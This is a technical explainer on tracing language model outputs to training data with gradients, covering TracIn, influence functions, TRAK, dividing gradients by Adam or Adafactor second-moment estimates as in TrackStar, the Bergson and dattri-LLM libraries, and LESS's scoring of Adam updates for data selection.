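# Optimizer-aware and normalized gradients for tracing language model outputs to training data

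## How gradients are used to trace a model's output to its training data

Training data attribution estimates which training examples a model's output depends on. For example, a language model might complete the prompt "Cadillac was formed in the city of:" with "Detroit". The prompt and its completion together form the query, and the candidates are all the documents in the training corpus, often hundreds of millions of them. Documents that a method ranks among those that most strongly support the query are called proponents.

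The direct way to measure a document's effect on a model is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and compare the two versions. This is impractical for large language models because even one training run takes a great deal of compute. Some methods fit their scores to real retraining runs, but Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) say in *TRAK* that an accurate fit may need tens or even hundreds of thousands of runs. Most tracing work on language models therefore estimates a document's effect from the gradients of a single trained model.

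### One training step on one document

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss on a document is the negative log of the probability it gave each actual next token, summed or averaged over the document. The per-example gradient is the vector of derivatives of one document's loss with respect to all the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as one parameter increases. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes this vector as the update that the example would contribute to training. This is true of plain gradient descent, except that the update has the opposite sign and is scaled by the step size.

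Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ with parameters $\theta$, $z_m$ for a training document and $z_q$ for the query. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with learning rate $\eta_t$ takes a step against the document's gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L(z_m,\theta_t)$$

A first-order Taylor expansion gives the effect of any small step on the query's loss:

$$L(z_q,\theta_{t+1}) \approx L(z_q,\theta_t) + \nabla L(z_q,\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)$$

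Putting the SGD step into the expansion and rearranging yields

$$L(z_q,\theta_t) - L(z_q,\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\, \nabla L(z_q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_m,\theta_t)$$

The left side is the drop in the query's loss, so a positive dot product predicts that training on the document will make the model better at the query, and a negative one predicts the opposite. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, the learning rate is 0.01 and the query gradient is (2, −1). A document with gradient (3, 1) has a dot product of 5 with the query gradient, and one step on it lowers the query's loss by about 0.05. A document with gradient (−1, 2) has a dot product of −4, and a step on it raises the loss by about 0.04. A document with gradient (1, 2) also moves the parameters, but at a right angle to the query gradient, so to first order the query's loss doesn't change.

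The approximation drops terms that grow with the square of the step, which is tolerable because learning rates are small. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, using a network of 240,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits. Over the training steps and 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. This supports the approximation, though the network is tiny compared with language models.

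### Summing over training

The method that Pruthi and colleagues built on this derivation is TracIn. In its ideal form it adds up the actual drop in the query's loss at every step that used the document. If each step uses one document, these drops, summed over all documents, equal the total fall in the query's loss between the start and the end of training. The ideal form thus divides a real, measurable quantity among the documents. It also requires knowing the query before training starts, so the practical version replaces the actual drops with dot products and the full run with $k$ saved checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$:

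$$\text{TracIn}(z_m,z_q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z_m,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z_q,\theta_i)$$

The formula assumes that, between checkpoints, training visits each document once and keeps the learning rate constant. Pruthi and colleagues call documents with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

The sum's accuracy depends on which checkpoints it includes. On the digit classifier, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the last checkpoint did, because the loss flattens and the gradients shrink late in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also lists reliance on a few selected checkpoints as a possible source of error.

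### The curvature correction

An older line of work poses a different question: how would the finished model differ if one document had carried slightly more weight in the training set? Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took the answer from robust statistics. Suppose training has reached the minimum $\hat\theta$ of the average loss, and add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to document $z_m$. The minimum then moves by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\hat\theta)$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. By the chain rule, the query's loss changes at the rate

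$$\frac{dL(z_q)}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla L(z_q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m,\hat\theta)$$

If the sign is flipped, a high score means helpful, as with TracIn. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix leaves the plain dot product.

The inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, accounts for how the other training data limits one document's effect on the model. Where the training loss curves steeply, even a small change to the model raises the loss on other examples a lot, so one document can't shift the model as far as it could where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang showed the difference $H^{-1}$ makes with a classifier that separates handwritten ones from sevens. Without it, the calculation rated every training image with the same label as the test image as helpful, even though many were harmful.

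The derivation requires a strictly convex loss and a model at its minimum, and deep networks meet neither condition. For logistic regression on digits, which meets both, Koh and Liang found that the predicted changes closely matched those from deleting an image and retraining. Pruthi and colleagues object to using deletion as the counterfactual, because if a document has near-copies in the corpus, deleting one of them may change nothing even though the copies together shaped the model. Computation is a harder limit. With $n$ examples and $p$ parameters, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations, and for a model of 8 billion parameters the matrix would have $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries. Every method that works at this scale replaces it with something easier to compute.

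### Random projection and TRAK

Even the plain dot product takes too much storage or computation if done naively. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages. Storing one full gradient per passage, at four bytes a number, would take roughly 12 million terabytes. Recomputing the gradients would avoid this storage but require another pass over the corpus for each new query.

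Random projection shortens the vectors. Draw a matrix $P$ with $d$ rows and $p$ columns, where $d$ is far smaller than $p$, and give it independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and variance $1/d$. Then $P^\top P$ equals the identity on average, so for any two gradients $g$ and $g'$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Pg)\cdot(Pg')\right] = g\cdot g'$$

A larger $d$ makes the estimates less noisy, and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that they are close to the true values with high probability. A researcher computes each document's short vector once and stores it in an index. Each new query then requires one gradient, one projection and a quick dot product with each stored vector. With $d = 65{,}536$, the index of Chang and colleagues took up 87 terabytes.

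For a model that large, $P$ would itself have about $5\times10^{14}$ entries. Pruthi and colleagues had already described a way round this. The gradient of a weight matrix is itself a matrix $G$, so two small random matrices can compress it from the left and the right:

$$P_1\, G\, P_2^\top \in \mathbb{R}^{\sqrt d\times\sqrt d}$$

Chang and colleagues pool their model's layers into 16 blocks and compress each block to 64 × 64 numbers in this way. More recent work compresses gradients further. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) builds on LoRIF, which factorizes each projected gradient, and stores 64 numbers per layer instead of the 1,024 in the projected matrix. Researchers have applied LoRIF to models with 70 billion parameters. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used *dattri-LLM*, a software library for attribution, to run several methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four GPUs.

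TRAK, introduced by Park and colleagues in 2023, combines projection with a curvature correction, and later methods modify its procedure. It treats the trained network as a linear function of its parameters near their final values, so that an example's gradient serves as its feature vector. It differentiates the log-odds of the correct answer instead of the loss, projects each gradient to a short vector $\phi$ of length $d$, and stacks the vectors of all training examples as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$. The autocorrelation matrix $R=\Phi^\top\Phi$ replaces the Hessian. It is only $d \times d$, and it never has the negative eigenvalues that a deep network's true Hessian can have. The score of training example $i$ for query $q$ is $\phi_q^\top R^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the model's probability of the correct answer on example $i$. The last factor shrinks the scores of examples for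 which this probability is already high. TRAK averages these quantities over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and sets small scores to zero. On image classifiers and a small fine-tuned language model, it predicted the effects of changing the training set about as well as the retraining-based methods, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

### How researchers check the scores

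Two common measures use documents labeled as correct, such as those that state the queried fact. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is one divided by the rank of the first correct document, averaged over queries. Recall@k is the share of correct documents that appear in the top $k$ results or, in some studies, the share of queries with at least one correct document in the top $k$.

The other measures test the effect on the model. Chang and colleagues' tail-patch score is the change in the target text's probability after one more training step on a retrieved document. A remove-and-retrain test deletes the top-ranked documents, retrains the model and records how much worse it does on the query. Park and colleagues also use a graded version of this test, the linear datamodeling score. They train models on many random subsets of the data and compute the rank correlation, across these models, between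 a model's output and the summed scores of the examples in its subset.

The two kinds of measure can give very different results. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 300 million parameters on short abstracts and traced the facts it had learned. At finding abstracts that state the fact, TRAK reached an MRR of 0.42, compared with 0.77 for BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula that doesn't use the model. Yet removing the abstracts that TRAK ranked highest cut the model's accuracy by 34%, compared with 10% for those BM25 ranked highest and 12% for those the benchmark labels as stating the fact. The test covered only 50 queries and the labels may contain errors, but the gap is large and has plausible explanations. A model can combine two facts to reach a third, or learn from one abstract's phrasing how to complete another.

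### Where language models break the basic score

The derivation behind TracIn put SGD's step into the Taylor expansion. Developers usually train language models with Adam or one of its relatives, and Pruthi and colleagues noted from the start that the formula should change for such optimizers. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for every parameter. With $g_t$ for the gradient of the current batch, and all operations elementwise,

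$$m_t - m_{t-1} = (1-\beta_1)\left(g_t - m_{t-1}\right), \qquad V_t - V_{t-1} = (1-\beta_2)\left(g_t^2 - V_{t-1}\right)$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t}+\epsilon}$$

The first moment $m$ averages recent gradients, and the second moment $V$ averages their squares. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, which gives $\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\hat V_t = V_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$. The defaults are $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$ for the decay rates and $\alpha=0.001$ for the step size, and a tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Because the update divides by $\sqrt{V}$, a parameter whose gradient stays at 10 and one whose gradient stays at 0.01 both move by about $\alpha$ per step.

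Adam stores two extra numbers per parameter. Adafactor, from Shazeer and Stern (2018), in *Adafactor*, cuts this memory. For a weight matrix it keeps only running averages of the row sums $r_i$ and column sums $c_j$ of the squared gradients, and rebuilds the second moment from them:

$$V_{ij} = \frac{r_i\,c_j}{\sum_k r_k}, \qquad U_{ij} = \frac{G_{ij}}{\sqrt{V_{ij}}}$$

A matrix of 4,096 by 16,384 weights then needs 20,480 stored numbers instead of 67 million. The recommended form of Adafactor also drops the first moment, shrinks the update $U$ if the typical entry of $U$ exceeds a threshold, and scales the step to the size of the weights. Chang and colleagues trained their models with Adafactor.

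Under either optimizer, a document's effect on the parameters is no longer a multiple of its gradient, so the raw dot product doesn't predict the drop in the query's loss. *OptiSelect* (2026) likewise states that TracIn fits the dynamics of SGD and ignores the optimizer's rescaling of each parameter.

A document's length also affects the size of its gradient. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, average the loss over tokens and find that short examples have larger gradients. Chang and colleagues sum over tokens instead, so long passages have larger gradients. In both cases, a raw dot product scores some documents higher just because of their length. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) treats raw, unit-length and Adam-adjusted gradients as three separate ways of representing an example.

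Finally, a document of 2,048 tokens contains about that many predictions, and its gradient is the sum of their gradients. Liu and colleagues show that, for a single linear layer, the dot product of two documents' gradients is a sum over every pair of token positions, one from each document. A passage that repeats something loosely related to the query can therefore get a high score from many small matches. Scoring tokens separately would reveal this, but Xia and colleagues judged it extremely demanding computationally and kept one gradient per sequence.

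## Dividing gradients by the optimizer's second-moment estimates

The most direct way to account for the optimizer in the score is to divide the gradients by $\sqrt V$ before comparing them. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) adjusted TracIn-style scores for the optimizer in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, an early study of fact tracing, the search for the training documents behind a model's factual prediction. Chang and colleagues later made the division the first correction in TrackStar, the method they used to trace the outputs of their 8-billion-parameter model.

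The calculation starts from the loss gradient $g(z)$ of a document or query $z$. For a query, Chang and colleagues count only the tokens of the completion. They include every parameter except those of the layer that turns tokens into vectors. Next they divide each entry by the square root of the optimizer's estimate for that parameter, and only then do they apply the random projection:

$$\tilde g_j(z) = \frac{g_j(z)}{\sqrt{V_j}}, \qquad \phi(z) = P\,\tilde g(z)$$

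The dot product of two such short vectors approximates $\tilde g(z_q)\cdot\tilde g(z_m)$. TrackStar applies further corrections to the short vectors.

### Outlier parameters and the optimizer's step

In a dot product of two gradients, each parameter contributes the product of its two entries. If one parameter's gradients are typically ten times as large as another's, it contributes about a hundred times as much to the score, whether or not it is relevant to the query. Chang and colleagues give this as a reason for the division, citing earlier findings that a few components of transformers have far larger values than the rest.

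Shazeer and Stern found a likely case while testing ways to estimate $V$ with less memory. Their translation model used the same weight matrix to represent and predict tokens, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model trained about as well when they replaced each entry of $V$ with the average of its row, but much worse when they used the average of its column. They suspect that the rows of very frequent tokens receive much larger gradients than the rows of rare ones, a difference that column averages erase.

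A blog post, *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left*, demonstrates the effect of this division in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Its author trained one version on ordinary images and another on images with extra input features that had large values but no connection to the digit. The test measured how often a training image of the same digit scored higher, by cosine, than an image of a different digit. With the irrelevant features present, the division raised this figure from 72.8% to 95.4%, but on the ordinary images it lowered the figure from 100% to 95.4%. The post offers these numbers as an aid to intuition and warns against reading them as evidence about language models. They still illustrate a general risk. The division helps when large gradient entries are misleading, but it can hurt when they aren't, because it discards the information in an entry's size and amplifies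 entries that are usually close to zero.

Chang and colleagues also argue that the corrected gradient is more faithful to training. Adafactor without momentum moves a weight matrix along $-G/\sqrt V$, so within one matrix the corrected gradient of a batch is exactly parallel to the step. Between matrices the match is looser, because the recommended form of Adafactor also scales each matrix's step to the size of its weights, and the correction omits this factor. The algebra of a single step shows that this argument supports only part of what TrackStar does with the correction.

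### Dividing one gradient or both

Suppose the optimizer takes one step on document $z_m$. Leave out momentum and treat $V$ as fixed, so that the step is $-\alpha\, g_m/\sqrt V$. Putting this into the first-order expansion of the query's loss gives

$$L(z_q,\theta_t)-L(z_q,\theta_{t+1}) \approx \alpha\sum_j \frac{g_{q,j}\,g_{m,j}}{\sqrt{V_j}}$$

Only the document's gradient has a divisor. The query's gradient measures how the loss responds to a change in the parameters, and the optimizer does nothing to it. This is the one-sided correction. TrackStar divides both gradients, and the two square roots multiply to give $V$ itself:

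$$\tilde g_q\cdot\tilde g_m = \sum_j \frac{g_{q,j}\,g_{m,j}}{V_j}$$

This two-sided form comes from influence functions, which put an inverse Hessian between the two gradients, rather than from the optimizer's step. The common Gauss–Newton approximation replaces the Hessian with the average outer product of the gradients, $\mathbb{E}[g g^\top]$. The diagonal entries of that matrix are the average squared gradients $\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]$, which $V$ estimates. Setting the off-diagonal entries to zero reduces the inverse to $1/V_j$ for each parameter. Dividing each gradient by $\sqrt V$ therefore applies a diagonal curvature correction, because the two factors of $1/\sqrt{V_j}$ multiply to $1/V_j$.

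This involves two approximations. First, a diagonal matrix ignores every interaction between parameters. Second, for a language model's loss, the gradient outer products match the Gauss–Newton matrix on average only if the next tokens are sampled from the model's own predictions. Using the actual next tokens from the text instead gives the empirical Fisher matrix, which can differ from the Gauss–Newton matrix.

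An example with two parameters shows how much the second division can matter. Let $\sqrt V=(10,1)$, so gradients of the first parameter are typically ten times as large as those of the second. The query's gradient is $(10,1)$, document A's is $(8,-1)$ and document B's is $(1,1)$. Each score sums one term per parameter.

| Score | Divisor of each term | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | none | 80 − 1 = 79 | 10 + 1 = 11 |
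| One-sided | $\sqrt V$ | 8 − 1 = 7 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Two-sided | $V$ | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |

Document A agrees with the query on the first parameter, which adds 80 to its raw score, and disagrees on the second, which subtracts 1. Dividing once reduces the 80 to 8, which still outweighs the disagreement. Dividing twice reduces it to 0.8, too little to outweigh it, so only the two-sided score ranks B above A. With a divisor of $V^p$, A scores $80/100^p-1$ and B scores $10/100^p+1$, and their order changes at about $p=0.77$. This is between the optimizer's step, which corresponds to $p=0.5$, and the curvature correction, which corresponds to $p=1$.

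The right ranking depends on what one wants to estimate. If the aim is to predict the effect of one more step, A is the better document, since it lowers the query's loss by about $7\alpha$ and B lowers it by about $2\alpha$. If the aim is to predict how the finished model would differ had the document carried more weight, the curvature of the training loss matters. Under the Gauss–Newton approximation, large squared gradients on the first parameter mean that the loss curves steeply along it, so A's large gradient there would change the parameter little.

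Matching the optimizer's update thus justifies dividing the document's gradient but not the query's. Dividing the query's gradient as well requires the curvature argument or the practical argument about outliers. The ablations of Chang and colleagues don't separate these justifications because they compare dividing both gradients with dividing neither. Dividing both raised the MRR of unit-normalized gradients from 0.266 to 0.300. LESS, the data-selection method of Xia and colleagues, divides only the training example's gradient, comparing the example's Adam update, including momentum, with a raw query gradient.

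A plain dot product is the same whether we divide both gradients by $\sqrt V$ or only one of them by $V$. In the example, dividing only the query by $V$ gives $(0.1, 1)$, and the dot products are still −0.2 and 1.1. The two methods are not equivalent under cosine similarity. Bergson's *Gradient Preprocessing*, a documentation page for an open-source attribution library, explains that for curvature corrections in general, scaling a document's gradient to unit length undoes a one-sided correction, so half of the correction has to be applied to each side before the scaling.

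Dividing both gradients by $\sqrt V$, rather than only the query's by $V$, can also reduce the noise from random projection. The variance of a projected dot product grows with the product of the two vectors' squared lengths. For document A, dividing only the query by $V$ leaves vectors of length 1.0 and 8.1, whereas dividing both by $\sqrt V$ gives lengths of 1.4 and 1.3. Both estimate the same score, but the typical projection error is about four times as large in the first case, because the outlier parameter still inflates the document's gradient.

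### Why the division comes before the projection

$V$ has one entry for each parameter, but after a dense random projection, no entry of the gradient corresponds to a single parameter. The two-parameter example shows how this affects the correction. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees replaces the two entries with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. The query becomes $(7.78, 6.36)$, document A becomes $(4.95, 6.36)$ and document B becomes $(1.41, 0)$. A rotation preserves dot products, so the raw scores are still 79 and 11.

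Dividing after the rotation does not correct the scores. If the two original gradient entries are uncorrelated across the training data, both rotated entries have a second moment of $(100+1)/2=50.5$. Dividing every entry by $\sqrt{50.5}$ turns the scores into 1.56 and 0.22, so A still leads by the same ratio. The outlier now contributes equally to both entries, so rescaling each entry separately cannot isolate it. Dividing before rotating gives the correct scores, −0.2 and 1.1.

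A dense random projection does the same on a larger scale. Each entry of the short vector is a randomly weighted sum over all the parameters, so an outlier contributes to every entry and the entries all have similar second moments. A correction that uses a full matrix, such as TRAK's $R$, rather than a separate divisor for each entry can still shrink a direction that spans many projected entries. But it can adjust only as many directions as the short vector has entries. TrackStar's vector has 65,536, so an 8-billion-parameter model has over 100,000 parameters per entry. Chang and colleagues therefore present division before projection as a finer correction than TRAK's, and they also apply $R$ afterwards.

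### Two-sided projection and Adafactor's row and column sums

TrackStar's projection, with a small random matrix on each side of a weight matrix's gradient $G$, has a structure that can make the division cheaper. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ of the result is

$$\left(P_1 G P_2^\top\right)_{ab} = \sum_{i,j} P_{1,ai}\,P_{2,bj}\,G_{ij}$$

This is still a random weighted sum of all the entries of $G$, but each weight is now the product of a row weight and a column weight.

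This structure saves memory but makes the scores noisier, because the products aren't independent of one another. The noise is worst when $G$ is the outer product of two vectors, as it is for a single token position in a linear layer. When such a $G$ is projected to 64 by 64 numbers, its squared length has a standard deviation of about 25% of the true value, compared with about 2% for a dense projection of the same size. Summing over many different token positions reduces the error. In the digit experiment of *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left*, the share of correct comparisons on ordinary images fell from 95.4% with full corrected gradients to 86.9% with a dense projection to 144 numbers and 71.9% with a two-sided projection of the same size. A dense projection is practical for that small network but not for a large language model.

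Adafactor's estimate of $V$, built from row sums $r_i$ and column sums $c_j$, fits this structure. With $s$ for the sum of all the $r_i$, it is $V_{ij}=r_i c_j/s$, so the divisor splits into a factor for the row and a factor for the column:

$$\frac{G_{ij}}{\sqrt{V_{ij}}} = \sqrt{s}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{r_i}}\;G_{ij}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{c_j}}$$

Let $D_r$ and $D_c$ be the diagonal matrices with the row sums and the column sums on their diagonals. The projected, corrected gradient is then

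$$P_1\left(\frac{G}{\sqrt V}\right)P_2^\top = \sqrt s\,\left(P_1 D_r^{-1/2}\right) G \left(P_2 D_c^{-1/2}\right)^\top$$

One can therefore rescale the columns of the two projection matrices once and apply the rescaled matrices to every document's raw gradient. This is mathematically equivalent to dividing each gradient before projecting it, but does not require a separate pass over the gradient.

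This matters because a linear layer's gradient is itself a sum of outer products. Liu and colleagues write it as $G=\sum_t g_t a_t^\top$, where $a_t$ is the layer's input at token position $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. With the rescaled matrices, a program can project each $g_t$ and each $a_t$ and add up the small outer products without forming $G$. For a document of 2,048 tokens and a layer of 4,096 by 16,384 weights, this takes about 2.7 billion multiplications. Forming the full gradient and then projecting it takes about 142 billion, roughly fifty times as many. Over the whole job, the saving is only about a third of the multiplications in such layers, because both methods must also run the model forward and pass the loss gradient back through its layers.

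Adam keeps a separate second-moment estimate for every weight, and a layer's matrix of estimates generally doesn't split into a row factor times a column factor. The program therefore has to form each document's full gradient in that layer, 67 million numbers in this example, and divide it entry by entry before projecting it.

Adafactor's estimate uses less memory than a full one but is coarser. Shazeer and Stern prove that it is the best approximation of its kind under a standard measure of divergence, and that it is exact whenever the true $V$ is a row factor times a column factor. For example, a second-moment matrix with rows $(100, 10)$ and $(10, 1)$ has row sums and column sums of 110 and 11 and a total of 121, and the formula returns the original entries. For a matrix with rows $(100, 1)$ and $(1, 100)$, all row and column sums are 101, so the formula returns 50.5 everywhere and the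 division changes only the overall scale. Adafactor's $V$ therefore reflects unusually large gradients across a row or column but can miss those of single weights. Chang and colleagues describe their correction as acting on individual outlier components. For the weight matrices that Adafactor factorizes, this is true only to the extent that the outliers line up in rows and columns. T5X, the software in which they trained their models, has a default minimum dimension of 128 for factorizing, so smaller parameters keep a full estimate.

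### Models released without optimizer states

All this requires a saved copy of $V$. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bergson* that only the final checkpoint is available for open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen. A file of weights doesn't include the optimizer's running averages, and they can't be recovered from the weights.

It is possible to estimate $V$ afresh, however. One runs the released model on a sample of $n$ documents, computes their gradients and averages the squares:

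$$\hat V_j = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_j(z_i)^2$$

Bergson does this, and its documentation uses a sample of 10,000 items. For a corpus the size of the one Chang and colleagues searched, this would be about 0.003% of the passages, so the extra computation is negligible. It also requires no new data when the training corpus is public, because attribution already requires the candidate documents. If the corpus is private, $\hat V$ has to be estimated from a substitute and will reflect that substitute.

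The fresh estimate uses only gradients at the final checkpoint, while the optimizer's also averages over earlier steps, when the parameters were slightly different. At Adam's default decay rate of 0.999, about half of the weight in $V$ falls on the last 700 steps. Shazeer and Stern found that such a slow average can lag behind the current gradients during training. They tracked the typical size of an entry of $g/\sqrt V$, which should stay close to 1. It did so with a decay rate of 0.9 but fluctuated widely with 0.999. The fresh estimate doesn't have this lag. For scores computed at the final checkpoint, it may be the better estimate of current gradient sizes, though it is a worse record of what the optimizer did.

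Another difference is that the optimizer squares the average gradient of a batch, while the formula above squares each document's gradient. Averaging over $B$ documents cancels most of their individual variation, so if the mean gradient is small, as one would expect late in training, the squared batch gradient is about $1/B$ times the average squared gradient of a single document. When this holds for every parameter, the factor doesn't change the ranking of documents or the cosines. It does not hold for parameters whose gradients still have the same sign for most documents, so the two estimates weight those parameters differently.

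The query and document gradients must be normalized with the same estimate, whichever one is chosen. If each side had its own $V$, the product of the two square roots would no longer match the curvature of a single training loss. Bergson's instructions are therefore to apply the same normalizer to both sides.

### The correction in Bergson and dattri-LLM

Quirke and colleagues compared Bergson with two older libraries, Kronfluence and dattri, and found that neither could normalize gradients by Adam or Adafactor second moments. Bergson can read these second moments from the optimizer state if it was saved. According to its programming reference, Bergson accepts a local checkpoint or an address on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and supports the formats of Adam, Adafactor and a compressed 8-bit version of Adam. It then creates a normalizer for each linear layer.

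Bergson applies the normalizer first, then the projection, then the curvature matrix, as TrackStar requires. Some of its defaults differ from those of Chang and colleagues. By default, Bergson projects each layer separately to 16 by 16 numbers, using random matrices whose entries are 1 or −1 instead of Gaussian. Liu and colleagues count 196 linear layers in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which would give 50,176 numbers per document, somewhat fewer than TrackStar's 65,536. Users can choose between Adam-style estimates and Adafactor-style estimates, which take less GPU memory. A single command, described in Bergson's *Trackstar*, runs the whole method and saves the normalizers along with the scores.

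Bergson can also average many query gradients into one. With a fixed $V$, normalizing before or after the averaging gives the same result, because the normalizer multiplies each entry by a constant. Bergson's documentation warns against normalizing afterward because the normalizer is nonlinear, but that isn't true when $V$ is fixed. Normalizing afterward is a problem if the program has already projected the gradients, since their entries then no longer correspond to parameters.

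In dattri-LLM the operation really is nonlinear. Liu and colleagues don't divide by a fixed $V$. For each example they compute the update that Adam would make, momentum included, and the example's own squared gradient enters the second moment:

$$v^{(i)} = \beta_2\, v + (1-\beta_2)\left(g^{(i)}\right)^2$$

Here $v$ is the optimizer's estimate before the step and $g^{(i)}$ is the gradient of example $i$. An example with an unusually large gradient on a parameter also increases the divisor for that parameter, which limits the resulting update. The calculation needs the optimizer's state at the step that used the example, so dattri-LLM performs it during training. The library attaches to an existing training run and transforms each gradient before storing it, so it doesn't need to keep the raw version. It can leave query gradients raw, which produces the one-sided score.

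Since the update rule works parameter by parameter, Liu and colleagues can't apply it after a random projection. They pair it with a random mask, which keeps a fixed random subset of the gradient's entries. Each remaining entry belongs to a known parameter, so the library can look up that parameter's moments. The library also doesn't have to form the full gradient, because it can compute the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ separately, by multiplying the $i$-th entry of $g_t$ by the $j$-th entry of $a_t$ and summing over token positions.

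A mask is a cruder form of compression than a projection. If a few parameters account for most of a dot product, the result depends heavily on whether the mask includes them. Dividing by $\sqrt V$ should reduce this problem because it brings the entries closer to a common size, but the number of entries still matters. Liu and colleagues compared masks of 512 and 8,192 entries per layer, averaging scores over ten non-overlapping masks at each size. On all three models they tested, the larger masks gave scores that agreed better with the effects of removing a training sequence and retraining.

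## Scoring the full Adam update rather than the gradient

Dividing a document's gradient by a fixed $\sqrt V$ leaves out Adam's momentum $m$ and the document's own effect on $V$. Some methods therefore score the update Adam would make on a document, or follow that update's effects through later training.

### LESS

Xia and colleagues built LESS in 2024 to choose fine-tuning data for a specific skill. The user supplies a few examples of the target task, which serve as the query. LESS searches a pool of about 270,000 instructions and responses for the 5% that should most lower the loss on those examples.

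Adam's update depends on its moments $m$ and $V$, which depend on the data the model has already seen, but LESS is supposed to choose that data. Xia and colleagues avoid this circularity with a warm-up run. They fine-tune Llama-2-7B on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs (passes through the data), and save the model and Adam's moments after each epoch. To reduce the computation, they use LoRA, which freezes the model's 7 billion original weights and trains small matrices added to them, with 135 million parameters in total.

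At each checkpoint, LESS computes the step Adam would take if a single training example $z_m$, with gradient $g_m$, made up the whole next batch:

$$m' = \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g_m, \qquad V' = \beta_2 V + (1-\beta_2)\,g_m^2, \qquad \Gamma(z_m) = \frac{\hat m'}{\sqrt{\hat V' + \epsilon}}$$

The target examples keep their raw gradients. LESS projects both kinds of vector to 8,192 numbers with the same random matrix, then adds up their cosines over the four checkpoints:

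$$\text{score}(z_m) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i\,\cos\!\left(\bar g_q^{(i)},\,\Gamma^{(i)}(z_m)\right)$$

Here $\bar g_q^{(i)}$ is the average gradient of the target examples at checkpoint $i$, and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that epoch. LESS uses the average because, with the rate at each individual step, an example could score higher only because it came up early. The cosine keeps short examples from dominating. If the target task has several subtasks, LESS scores each example against every subtask and keeps the highest score. Computing the vectors for the whole pool took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, but selecting data for a new task then took less than a minute.

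As in dattri-LLM, the example's own contribution to $V'$ limits how far it can move a parameter. With Adam's default decay rates and no bias correction, a parameter with $m=0$ and $V=1$ gets an update of 0.1 from a gradient of 1, whether or not $V$ is updated. A gradient of 100 would give an update of 10 with $V$ fixed, but only about 3.0 when $V'$ includes its square. The update can't exceed $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}\approx 3.16$ for any gradient.

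This limit is much weaker in real training, where the example shares its batch with others. Xia and colleagues use batches of 128, so a gradient of 100 adds only 0.78 to the batch gradient. If the other gradients cancel out, its square adds about 0.0006 to $V$. Xia and colleagues argue that scoring each example as its own batch leaves the ranking unchanged, because SGD divides every example's contribution by the same batch size. They say the same follows for Adam. It does for the momentum, which is linear in the gradient, but not for $V$, which depends on the gradient's square.

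The momentum from earlier steps is the same for every candidate. With a fixed $V$, it would add the same amount to every dot product, so it wouldn't change the ranking. It does affect a ranking by cosine similarity, because an example with a small gradient has an update that is mostly old momentum, regardless of the example's content.

### How much the Adam update helps LESS

Xia and colleagues tested the Adam update by replacing it with either the raw gradient, as in SGD, or only the gradient's sign. The sign is a natural candidate because Adam's first update is almost exactly the gradient's sign when both averages start from zero. For this test, they ran the warm-up on the whole pool, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 5% that each version selected. They evaluated the resulting models on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), TydiQA (questions about passages in several languages) and BBH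 (reasoning problems).

| Selection by | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| Sign of the gradient | 49.7 | 54.8 | 39.0 | 47.8 |
| Raw gradient (SGD) | 50.9 | 58.1 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| Adam update | 51.6 | 57.9 | 41.9 | 50.5 |

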